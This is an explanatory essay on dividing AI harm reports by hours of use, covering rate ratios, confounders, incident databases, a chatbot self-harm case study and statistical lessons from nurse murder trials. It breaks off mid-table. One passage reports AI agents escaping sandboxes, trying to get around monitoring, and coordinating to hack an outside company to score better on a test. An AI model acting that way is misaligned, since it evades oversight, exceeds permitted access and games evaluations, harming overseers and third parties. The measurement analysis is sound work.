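# Harm rates for AI adjusted for hours of use, and how differences in use can create false links between a deployment and harm reports

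## Reports, hours and rates: the ideas needed to compare deployments

A use-adjusted harm rate is the number of harms linked to a product divided by the amount of use the product gets. Road safety and medicine have long used such rates. In air travel, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to *Defining an "AI Incident"*, a page from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI harms. These rates are newer for AI products and much less reliable, mostly because neither harms nor hours of use are easy to count.

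Suppose that newspapers, lawsuits and complaint sites together link 60 harms to a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, and 10 to a homework tool that schools buy. The app may be more dangerous, people may spend far more time on it, or reporters may be looking for stories about companion apps while nobody looks for stories about homework tools. The counts fit all three explanations, which call for different responses, from a redesign to perhaps nothing at all.

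### The basic terms

A *harm report* is a recorded allegation that an AI system contributed to a harm, such as a news story in which parents blame a chatbot for their daughter's self-harm. A report is distinct from the harm itself, since many harms are never recorded and some allegations are wrong. The *deployment context* is the product or setting in which people use the system. The same language model can run in several contexts, such as a companion app, a general assistant and a school tool.

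*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, a definition close to the one in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes tracking AI harms with methods from epidemiology. It can be measured in hours, users or conversations, or in miles for a robotaxi and decisions for a program that screens job applicants. The choice of unit can change a comparison greatly. If two apps have a million users each, but people use one for ten minutes a week and the other for two hours a day, their exposure is equal in users but differs 84-fold in hours.

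A *harm rate* is the number of harms, or harm reports, divided by exposure. A *rate ratio* is one context's harm rate divided by another's. If a companion app has 30 reports per million hours and a general assistant has 10, the ratio is 3. The *hazard* is the chance of harm per unit of exposure at a given moment of use, and it can vary a lot within one person's week. An hour with a chatbot during a crisis probably carries a higher hazard than an hour spent on a cover letter, and a harm rate averages over both.

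A *confounder* affects both which deployment people use and how likely they are to come to harm, and so creates a link between the two that the deployment did not cause. Distress may be one, because people in distress may be more likely to open a companion app than a coding assistant, and more likely to come to harm that week whatever they open. Age may be another. Mengesha and colleagues note that character platforms, where users talk with invented personas, are popular with teenagers. Most of the high-profile suicide cases that involve chatbots also concern teenagers.

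A *mediator* is something the context changes and through which it causes harm. By their account, the same platforms hold people's attention by agreeing with them and validating what they think. If that design keeps a lonely user talking half the night, and the long sessions harm the user, the hours are a mediator. Time spent can therefore be a neutral measure of the opportunity for harm or part of how the harm happens, and a log of hours can't be used to tell which.

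### Three factors in every count

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how widely people use a system, how often a unit of use leads to harm, and how readily anyone observes and reports the harm. Written as an identity:

expected reports = exposure × hazard × reporting probability

The *reporting probability* is the share of real harms that lead to a harm report. "Expected" means the long-run average, and the actual count will vary around it. A low hazard can still produce a high count when exposure is very large. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that when a chatbot has millions of monthly users, even a fairly small chance of false output can affect thousands of people.

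Some invented figures show how a change in any one factor lifts the count from 10 to 60.

| | Hours of use | Harms per million hours | Share of harms reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework tool | 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| App with more use | 6 million | 100 | 1 in 10 | 60 |
| App with a higher hazard | 1 million | 600 | 1 in 10 | 60 |
| App with more reporting | 1 million | 100 | 6 in 10 | 60 |

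Mixtures work too. Twice the hours and three times the hazard also give 60.

Suppose the companies then release their logs, which show 6 million hours of use for the companion app and 1 million for the homework tool. The app's 60 reports and the tool's 10 both work out to 10 reports per million hours. The rate ratio is 1, because the app had six times as many reports and six times as many hours of use.

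Equal counts can also come from very different rates. The University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Rate Models* (2020), a statistics tutorial, opens with two road intersections that each had 25 accidents. About 200,000 cars passed through one and 10,000 through the other, so the rates were one accident per 8,000 cars and one per 400, a twentyfold difference.

Dividing reports by hours corrects only for exposure. The resulting rate is the hazard multiplied by the probability that a harm is reported. If the companion app caused 200 harms per million hours but only one in 20 was reported, its report rate would still be 10 per million hours, the same as the homework tool's, even though its hazard would be twice as high.

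### Person-time

Epidemiologists call the denominator in such a rate *person-time*. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, calculates the rate by adding up the time researchers observed each person, then dividing the number of new cases by that total. Someone they follow for five years contributes five person-years. People who join late or drop out early count for the time they stayed.

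One of the lesson's examples follows women with and without diabetes for over a decade. Among the women without diabetes, 511 died over 36,653 person-years, and among the women with diabetes, 72 died over 1,862 person-years. The death rates were about 14 and 39 per 1,000 person-years, so the women with diabetes died at roughly 2.8 times the rate of those without it. The counts alone make diabetes look almost protective because the group without it was far larger.

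For a chatbot, the natural equivalent is the person-hour of use. A user who deletes the app after three hours contributes three person-hours, and one who talks to it every evening for a year contributes hundreds. The denominator should include only people who could be counted in the numerator. *Measures of Risk* gives the example of ovarian cancer, where the population at risk excludes men. Likewise, a rate of harm to minors should use only the hours that minors spent, because a company's total for all ages will make the rate look too low. Adding hours together also assumes that observing ten people for one year is equivalent to observing one person for ten, a convenient assumption that often fails, according to *Measures of Risk*.

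### The regression version

With two products a pocket calculator is enough. With a dozen products, several countries and monthly data, analysts usually turn to Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events. In its simplest form here it reads:

log(expected reports) = log(hours) + a + b × context

*Context* is 1 for the companion app and 0 for the homework tool. Because the quantity of interest is the rate, the model starts as log(expected reports / hours) = a + b × context. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, so the left side equals log(expected reports) − log(hours). Moving log(hours) to the right side gives the equation above. The University of Virginia Library derives it in the same steps.

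The log(hours) term is the *offset*. The computer estimates a and b from the data but keeps the offset's coefficient fixed at one. *Regression models for 'event rate' data*, a set of McGill University course notes, defines an offset as a term whose coefficient is "KNOWN" to be 1. For AI harms, "known" is too strong, because the analyst is assuming that twice the hours bring twice the harm.

Undoing the logarithm gives each deployment's rate. Context is 0 for the homework tool, so its rate is exp(a). The companion app's rate is exp(a + b), and dividing it by the tool's rate gives the rate ratio, exp(b). In the example, a is about −11.5, the logarithm of 10 reports per million hours, and b is 0, so the rate ratio is 1. Without the offset, the same data give exp(b) = 6, because exp(b) is then the ratio of report counts. If the app's 60 reports had come from only 2 million hours, the model with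 the offset would give a b of about 1.1 and a rate ratio of 3.

The regression also gives a margin of error, which is wide when there are few reports. For 60 and 10 reports at equal rates, the usual 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.5 to just under 2. Even if reporting were equally complete for both products, these data would be consistent with the companion app being half as risky as the homework tool or nearly twice as risky. A University of Virginia Library example shows the same problem with real patients. Of 109 people who had a heart valve replaced, 21 died during follow-up. The model estimates that the death rate among patients aged 55 and over was 3.4 times that of younger patients, with an interval from 1.3 to 10.4.

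### Where the reports come from

Two collections supply most public counts of AI harms, and both start from the news. In the AI Incident Database, contributors submit mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists the five things editors check for: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the decision depends mostly on whether someone alleges that the event meets the criteria. The database uses "report" to mean a source document, so ten articles about one death count as ten reports but one incident, and the incident is the closer match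 to a harm report as defined here. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The newest batch included a cluster from Kosovo, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) attributes partly to a deliberate search of past local coverage.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the other collection. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily feed of news events, each made up of articles about the same event. Language models label each one as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. A "hazard" here is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, not the statistical hazard, which is a chance per hour. In September 2026 OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) held about 17,000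 incidents and hazards, including a bank chief executive's warning about job losses. Because the total includes events that only could lead to harm, dividing it by hours of use does not give a harm rate.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use both collections to count US conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, and the others were safety tests or general stories about chatbots. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

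By their estimates, conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and the bad responses among them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled while harm grew about 1.7-fold, so harm per conversation fell by nearly half. In the same year, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold. Those entries mostly describe something rarer and more serious than a bad response, so the two series need not move together. Still, if the estimates are sound, it would be wrong to read the sixfold rise in entries as a sixfold increase in danger, because harm per conversation fell.

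That "if" matters because the researchers estimated the number of bad responses instead of counting them. They multiplied their estimate of conversations by a share of undesired answers, which they worked out from figures OpenAI had published about its own models. They applied the same share to every company's chatbots, so the fall in harm per conversation is OpenAI's test result extended to the whole market.

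Analysts disagree about what to do with data in this state. Some would divide harm reports by the best available measure of use and compare the rates. Others would model the mix of use before making any comparison, because an hour with a user in crisis carries a different risk from an hour of homework help. The most sceptical would not compute rates from harm reports, since the reporting probability is unknown and may well differ between products.

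## The case for dividing harm reports by use

If reported AI harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or people may be using AI twice as much. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) argues that these explanations call for very different policies and that nobody can tell them apart without a denominator. Santoro, a professor of management, has advised the project behind the framework of Mengesha and colleagues, so his agreement with them on this point is unsurprising.

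Dividing harm reports by hours of use corrects only for exposure. If reports doubled while use stayed flat, the increase could come from more failures, better detection or a greater willingness to report.

The case for dividing harm reports by use is strong. Anyone who takes a doubling of reports to mean that the danger doubled is assuming that use stayed the same. This is a very poor assumption for chatbots. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. Even an analyst who wrongly guessed that use had tripled would be much closer to this sixfold growth than one who ignored use.

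### A count without a total

In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some models had escaped sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test them, and some had tried to get around monitoring. Within hours, Marcus (2026) repeated the figure in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* and called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents.

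"Toll" usually means people killed or hurt, but Mills's sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the incidents, and the count includes failed attempts. Marcus's question about the rest is fair, but answering it requires more than the count.

The story also doesn't include a total to compare with the count. It mentions only that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs on their models, or more. Twenty thousand incidents would be a rate of 5% in 400,000 runs and 0.5% in 4 million. Even those percentages would be unreliable, because some of the incidents happened in real use, for which there is no figure. Mills does report one actual rate, for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. But in those runs the model had no other way to solve the task, so the figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary work.

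Some events are serious whether they happen once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to do better on a cybersecurity test. But dividing harm reports by use matters for claims that agents are getting worse, or that one company's agents are worse than another's.

### Choosing the unit

Santoro thinks the problem largely disappears for driverless cars, where regulators can count both crashes and miles. In other areas, even the unit for measuring use is debatable. He cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but points out that the important number, how many hiring decisions AI actually shapes, is still unknown.

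For health care he describes three candidates. One is the *model output*, meaning every prediction, risk score or alert, whether or not a clinician looks at it. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of these, and current record systems can't trace which of them contributed to the patient's outcome. Another is the *AI-assisted decision*, in which a clinician responds to a system's recommendation. Most electronic records don't flag such decisions, though better logging could fix that. The coarsest is any *patient encounter* during which an AI system was active. Hospitals could estimate this most easily, but it counts encounters equally whether the AI's role was trivial or central.

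The choice can reverse a comparison. Take two invented hospitals with the same number of patients and the same number of harms:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 20 | 20 |
| Patient encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Model outputs | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 encounters | 20 | 20 |
| Harms per 1,000 decisions | 10 | 4 |
| Harms per 1,000 outputs | 0.05 | 0.2 |

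Hospital A looks 2.5 times as dangerous as hospital B per decision, but B looks four times as dangerous as A per output. Perhaps A's software produces many alerts that nobody reads. A vendor could improve its rate per output by making its software produce more outputs. Likewise, a chatbot that splits each answer into five short messages would look safer if harm were measured per message.

Santoro argues that even an accurate rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision can't show that the AI caused them, which would require a comparison with unassisted care. He also wants the denominator of any such rate broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment, since a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one group.

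### From a question to a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure that begins with a monitoring question specifying a subject, an opportunity, a risk event and a timeframe. In their chatbot case, the subject is US users' conversations with chatbots, the opportunity is a request for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a bad response, and the timeframe is a calendar year. A bad response therefore counts in the numerator only if it came in one of the conversations counted as exposure in the denominator.

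The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and grades the evidence for each. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. Tier 2 combines partial sources and stand-ins such as web traffic. At tier 3 there are no usable figures, so experts suggest a plausible range. At tier 4 the analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The weaker of the two grades sets the confidence in the result.

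Three of the five worked cases end without a classification: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, deepfake investment scams, and wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors. For the arrests, the evidence ranged from a handful of documented cases a year to about 60,000 searches by federal agencies, too wide a gap for an estimate. For the scams and cyberattacks, the problem was the denominator, because attackers don't report failed attempts.

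If both trends are clear enough, they place the case in one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Perhaps nothing new |

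The labels describe direction only. Total harm can grow for years under the label Mitigating, provided that use grows faster than the rate falls.

Finally, the analyst picks an uncertainty factor for each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in both periods). A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means that the true figure lies between 2 million and 8 million with 95% probability. A computer then repeatedly draws random values for all four estimates and classifies each draw by its trajectory, treating changes smaller than about 5% as flat.

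A further adjustment shrinks the weights when the draws differ in direction. Suppose exposure clearly rises, while harm per unit falls in 80% of draws and rises in 20%. The four trajectories then receive a combined weight of only 60% (80% minus 20%), and the other 40% goes to a fifth label, Unclassifiable.

### The chatbot case

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million weekly users, that would be roughly 1.3 million people a week.

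Mengesha and colleagues needed the equivalent figure for US users of all chatbots. They started from ChatGPT's weekly users, took 18% as the American share, and scaled up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. They got 34 million US weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the 0.15% to each month and added up the months to get the 4 million conversations for 2024 and the 12 million for 2025.

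They estimated that 60% of answers from ChatGPT's default model were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They multiplied the number of conversations each month by these shares to get the 2.4 million undesired answers for 2024 and the 4 million for 2025.

The matching entries in the AI Incident Database served as a minimum for the harm count. A language model was used to estimate how many harms each entry described, which gave totals of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general stories. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a disclosure about exposure was counted as harm. This had little effect on the result because the minimum was still far below the estimates, which were in the millions.

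They classed the case as Mitigating, with medium confidence, because exposure had grown faster than harm. Using uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, they gave weights of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating. Their formulas imply that harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the draws and rose in about 14%. The gap between these two shares, just under 70 percentage points, was the amount to be divided among the trajectories.

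The paper gives the fall in the rate as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 3 divided by 1.7 is 1.76. It should have divided the growth in harm by the growth in exposure, 1.7/3, which is 0.57, or 0.56 using the unrounded 4/2.4 instead of 1.7. The error doesn't matter, because the rate fell by a little over 40% either way.

A bigger problem is that the harm figure already contains the exposure figure:

harm per conversation = (conversations × share of undesired answers) ÷ conversations = share of undesired answers

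The number of conversations cancels out when bad responses are divided by conversations. For 2024 the rate is 60%, the same as the input share. For 2025 it is about a third, the average of 60%, 20% and 8% with more weight on the busier later months. The 0.15% does not affect the rate. If the true figure were 1.5%, there would be ten times as many conversations and ten times as many bad responses, so the rate would still fall from 60% to about a third. User numbers affect only how much weight each month gets.

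The finding therefore depends on how accurate the shares are. OpenAI tested two versions of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The earlier version behaved as the company wanted in 77% of them and the updated one in 91%. That leaves 23% and 9% undesired answers, close to the 20% and 8% in the estimate. But OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The 60% for the older GPT-4o is harder to trace because it does not appear in OpenAI's text. Mengesha and colleagues mention that OpenAI reported some results only as graphs or relative changes. They also had no data on models before GPT-4o.

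OpenAI reports that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a smaller cut than the 87% implied by a drop from 60% to 8%. If use grew steadily through 2025, the last three months held a little over a third of the year's conversations. If the clinicians' figure is also the better guide, and nothing improved until the October update, the average share of undesired answers would be about 18% lower in 2025 than in 2024, rather than the 44% lower that the published estimates imply. With the same uncertainty factors, the classifier would then assign about 73% to Unclassifiable and only 18% to Mitigating.

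That scenario may be too pessimistic, because the clinicians were also rating hard conversations and the August model may already have been an improvement. OpenAI separately estimates that its models' non-compliant answers on self-harm fell by 65% as it rolled out the update and other safeguards. The trend is probably in the right direction, at least for ChatGPT, but any estimate of its size is close to a guess.

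The random draws also wrongly treat errors in harm and exposure as independent. An overestimate of conversations inflates both, so it should cancel when harm is divided by exposure. Treating the errors as independent therefore makes the trend look less certain than the arithmetic warrants. The uncertainty that does matter is about the share of bad answers, and it is contained in a factor of 2 that the researchers describe as roughly estimated.

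The tripling of exposure is also uncertain, because the calculation applies the 0.15% that OpenAI published in October 2025 to two whole years. The estimated number of conversations therefore grows only as fast as the number of users. If people in crisis became more willing to confide in chatbots over that time, exposure more than tripled. Reviewers could resolve much of this uncertainty by reading a random sample of real conversations from each year and counting the bad responses. Harm and exposure would then come from separate observations, so dividing one by the other would add information.

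### When a steady bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues have a good reason for preferring trends to absolute rates. They argue that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods using the same method of measurement. Since a report rate is the hazard multiplied by the reporting probability, the comparison looks like this:

ratio of report rates = ratio of hazards × ratio of reporting probabilities

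Suppose the share of a companion app's harms that lead to a report stays at six in ten from year to year, while reports per million hours of use rise from 60 to 90. Harms per hour must then also have risen by half, and an analyst can work this out without knowing the share. Consistent errors in measuring hours of use cancel in the same way, so a traffic estimate that misses 40% of use each year will still give the right trend.

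The argument fails for comparisons between two products. If the homework tool has the same hazard as the app but only one in ten of its harms leads to a report, the app will look six times as dangerous every year, even though both reporting biases are stable.

An analyst can still compare the two trends. If the app's report rate rises by half while the tool's does not change, and the share of harms that get reported is constant for each, then the app has become more dangerous relative to the tool. The analyst would not know which was more dangerous to begin with.

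Even for comparisons over time, it is a strong assumption that the share of harms reaching a database stays steady. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise the AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. Because the chances multiply, making each step 10% more likely would raise the share of harms that reach the database by 77%, with no change in the harm itself. A famous lawsuit could plausibly raise several of these chances at once, because families who have read about it know to look at the chat logs.

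Some analysts might try to correct for media attention by dividing incident reports by the volume of AI news. OECD remarks that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using this share might remove some of the effect of the press's greater interest in AI generally, but a surge in stories about chip deals would also lower it without making anyone safer. Company data can also shift when measurement tools change. OpenAI says that its tools for measuring sensitive conversations will evolve and that later figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

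### An index for the whole industry

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI counterpart to road deaths per vehicle mile for *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, their report on insuring AI agents. No single source offers one, so they built two indices for 2023 to 2025. They scaled each data series to its 2023 value and averaged the results, patching some gaps in the early data.

The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines active users of ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens (chunks of text) processed by models, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts double.

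Incidents grew 3.77-fold over the two years and usage grew 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell to 19.6% of their starting value. Leaving out any one data series put that figure between 11.2% and 30.9%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which had patchy data for 2023.

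Leaving series out is a check on whether one source drives the result. It can't detect a bias that the sources share, and most of these sources have biases that Trout and colleagues describe themselves:

| Series | Possible distortion | Effect on the measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press attention grows along with use | Makes it too small |
| AI Incident Database | Routine failures stop making news | Makes it too large |
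| Company disclosures | Better detection finds more violations, and prevented harms count too | Makes it too small |
| Lawsuits | Filings depend on the legal market as well as on harm | Could go either way |
| Business spending | Falling prices hide some growth in use | Makes it too small |
| Active users | Users are a poor guide to how much each person uses AI | Could go either way |
| Tokens | Reasoning models and AI in Google searches inflate the count, while efficiency gains lower it | Could go either way |

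They suspect that underreporting in the incident database heavily outweighs the effect of attention. The database, which is the most direct record of harm in the index, therefore probably makes the fall look larger than it was.

Their reasoning about prevented harms is weaker. They argue that the incident index is inflated because it counts harms the companies stopped, so the true fall is even larger. But every series starts at 1, so counting prevented harms inflates growth only if they became a larger share of the entries. If prevented harms made up half of a company's entries in both 2023 and 2025, the growth would be the same without them. The same applies to duplicate notices, which they also treat as a reason to think the result is conservative.

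A single company decision can also account for most of a data series. In 2024, OpenAI removed a large number of shared chat links after it dropped the feature that made them discoverable. Those removals made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues reasonably excluded them, but other policy changes may be harder to spot.

Only one of their comparisons compares a company's incidents with its own usage. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell to 87.5% of its 2024 level. The combined index, by contrast, falls by more than half in an average year. They suggest that better detection hid some of the improvement at OpenAI. That may be true, but one year of data can't distinguish it from a real rate that barely moved. They call their overall finding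 directional, not definitive, and it supports little more than the claim that usage grew faster than recorded incidents.

Neither calculation compares one deployment with another. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for character platforms. Character AI, the largest of these platforms, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT. If Character AI's answers had got worse while ChatGPT's improved, the estimated rate for the whole market would still have fallen by the same amount, because it is calculated only from OpenAI's shares.

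## The case that equal hours are not equal risk: lessons from death clusters around nurses

Comparing rates per hour assumes that every hour is equally risky. On a hospital ward where most deaths happen in the morning, a nurse who works mostly mornings will see more deaths per hour than a colleague who works nights, even if both are equally careful. Prosecutors in several countries have treated such differences as a sign of murder. Statisticians who worked on those cases, several for the defence, have shown in detail how a rate correctly adjusted for hours can still mislead. Hours spent with chatbots probably differ in risk too, but the nurse cases are much better documented.

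*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, gives the fullest account of the statisticians' position. It recommends comparing the death rate on a nurse's shifts with the rate in otherwise similar periods, which are hard to find. Comparing her morning shifts with other nurses' night shifts is unfair if more patients die in the morning. Comparing only morning shifts may still be unfair if she works weekdays and death rates are different at weekends. Comparing the months before and after she was hired mixes up the effect of her arrival with the effects of every other change at the hospital, such as changes in staffing levels or in the kinds of patients it admits.

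### A ward with deadly mornings

Their worked example is an invented ward with three shifts a day. Over 15 days, 16 patients die in ways that investigators consider suspicious. Green has since corrected the counts in the printed table, and the corrected ones are these:

| | Shifts | Deaths | Expected deaths, nurse only | Expected deaths, nurse and morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse present, morning | 8 | 7 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
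| Nurse present, other shifts | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Nurse absent, morning | 7 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Nurse absent, other shifts | 28 | 4 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

Eight deaths occurred in the 10 shifts with the nurse present and eight in the 35 shifts without her, so the death rate per shift was 3.5 times as high when she was there. A Poisson regression with the logarithm of shifts as the offset gives the same ratio, with a p-value of 0.015. If her presence made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 1.5% of the time.

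The offset corrects for how many shifts she worked but not for which ones. Eight of her ten shifts were mornings, compared with seven of the other 35. Mornings on this ward had 11 deaths in 15 shifts, while the rest of the day had 5 in 30. To take this into account, the analyst adds a term for mornings:

log(expected deaths) = log(shifts) + a + b × nurse + c × morning

*Nurse* is 1 when she is present and *morning* is 1 on morning shifts. The computer calculates a, b and c so that the expected deaths add up to the real totals for her shifts (8), for mornings (11) and for the whole ward (16). Including mornings lowers the rate ratio for the nurse, exp(b), to about 1.8 and raises the p-value to 0.30. It also brings the expected deaths much closer to the real ones, as the last two columns of the table show.

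Simple division gives a similar result. If all 45 shifts were equally risky, about 3.6 of the 16 deaths would fall on her ten shifts. If mornings and other shifts each had their own average death rate, regardless of who was on duty, the expected number would be 6.2. The actual number was 8, so more than half of her apparent excess came from her timetable.

Green and colleagues conclude that these figures can't incriminate the nurse, which is what matters in a criminal court, but the figures don't show that she is safe either. The usual 95% interval for the adjusted ratio runs from about 0.6 to 5.7, so the data are consistent with a nurse who prevents deaths and with one who makes them more than five times as likely. The model also assumes that her presence multiplies the death rate by the same factor at all times of day. In the raw figures, the factor is about 1.5 in the mornings and 3.5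 at other times, but the 3.5 depends on a single death.

Adjustment can also help find a cause. In the summer of 1993, doctors at Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool saw five children with cystic fibrosis who needed surgery for a blocked intestine. Green and colleagues describe how researchers then compared 14 such cases with 56 other patients. Children treated in Liverpool had about twice the risk. After the researchers adjusted for use of a high-strength enzyme drug, the link with Liverpool was no longer statistically significant, but the drug was linked to the condition.

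If the hospital's doctors had prescribed more of the drug than doctors elsewhere, the drug's use would have been a mediator, not a confounder. Treatment in Liverpool would then have been more dangerous, and adjusting for the drug would have shown why.

### When suspicion decides what counts

The regression assumes that the count of suspicious deaths is correct. In a variation on the ward example, the investigators know who was on duty when they judge each death, and this influences them slightly. They count two more deaths as suspicious on the nurse's shifts, one in the morning and one at another time, and two fewer on the shifts without her, so the total is still 16.

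She now has 10 deaths in 10 shifts, compared with 6 in 35 without her, which makes the raw ratio 5.8. Adjusting for mornings reduces it to about 3.8, with a p-value of 0.027, which most researchers would call significant. The adjustment can't remove the error because mornings still have 11 deaths and other shifts still have 5. Adding the season or the day of the week would probably not help either, because being more suspicious of one nurse produces the same pattern in the data as an effect of that nurse.

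A larger example from the same report separates the effect of more deaths from the effect of more suspicion. A ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and its deaths double from 100 to 200 in the year a new nurse arrives, for reasons unrelated to her. If experts always consider 10% of deaths suspicious, the number of suspicious deaths rises from 10 to 20. If they consider 5% suspicious before her arrival and 15% afterwards, it rises from 5 to 30. This sixfold increase combines a doubling of deaths with a tripling of the share labelled suspicious. Hazard and reporting probability multiply in the same way in a rate of harm reports. An analyst who knew the two percentages could correct for the change in labelling, but investigators don't normally record such figures.

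There is some evidence that experts do judge this way. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists read the same autopsy findings about a dead child. They were more likely to rule the death a homicide if the child was described as black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was described as white and in the care of a grandmother. Some commentators replied that a pathologist is right to consider who was looking after a child. Even if so, a death that counts as suspicious partly because of who was present can't serve as independent evidence against that person in a roster analysis.

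Lucia de Berk was a nurse in the Netherlands whose murder convictions were later overturned. According to Gill (2026), in *There to care; not to kill*, experts in her case told the court they had judged some incidents unnatural because she was there.

He also describes a chart from the trial of Lucy Letby, an English nurse convicted of murdering seven babies. It listed 25 suspicious deaths and collapses against the 38 nurses on the unit, and it showed Letby present at every one. The chart covered the events she was charged with, and the prosecution had to drop one of them after learning that she had been absent. Gill, who campaigns for a retrial, reports that the main prosecution expert had identified about 20 other suspicious events for which she was not charged. It is unknown whether she helped care for those babies.

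A chart that lists only the charges against one nurse should show her present every time, whether or not she is guilty. The defence asked for a definition of a suspicious event, but the judge refused, reasoning that each charge had to be decided on its own medical evidence.

Green and colleagues recommend blinded review. A lead investigator who knows the whole case passes the medical records to pathologists, who decide which deaths are suspicious before they learn who was on duty. The RSS also wants panels independent of both the suspect and the employer to supervise such investigations, since a hospital may rather blame one nurse than its own staffing decisions.

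Another way to avoid biased labels is to count every death, suspicious or not. Prosecution experts did so in the Italian case of Daniela Poggiali.

### Nine nurses in Lugo

Poggiali worked at the Umberto I hospital in Lugo, near Ravenna, on a large ward for frail and often terminally ill patients. The median age of those who died was 87. Her last day there was April 8, 2014. That day, a 78-year-old patient, Rosa Calderoni, died a few hours after being admitted. Prosecutors accused Poggiali of injecting her with potassium chloride.

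The pathologist Franco Tagliaro and the statistician Rocco Micciolo analysed two years of deaths and shifts to support the charge. The ward occupied two wings of one floor. For each nurse, they counted the deaths in her own wing and in the opposite wing while she was working. *Statistical Analyses in the case of an Italian nurse* (Dotto, Gill and Mortera, 2022) reproduces the results for Poggiali and the eight nurses whose hours were closest to hers. Gill and Mortera had testified for the defence.

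| Nurse | Hours on duty | Deaths in her wing | Deaths in the opposite wing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,686 | 68 | 58 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 3,545 | 51 | 68 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3,554 | 64 | 60 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 3,535 | 70 | 53 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 3,625 | 64 | 41 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 3,532 | 43 | 65 | 0.66 |
| Poggiali | 3,577 | 139 | 52 | 2.67 |
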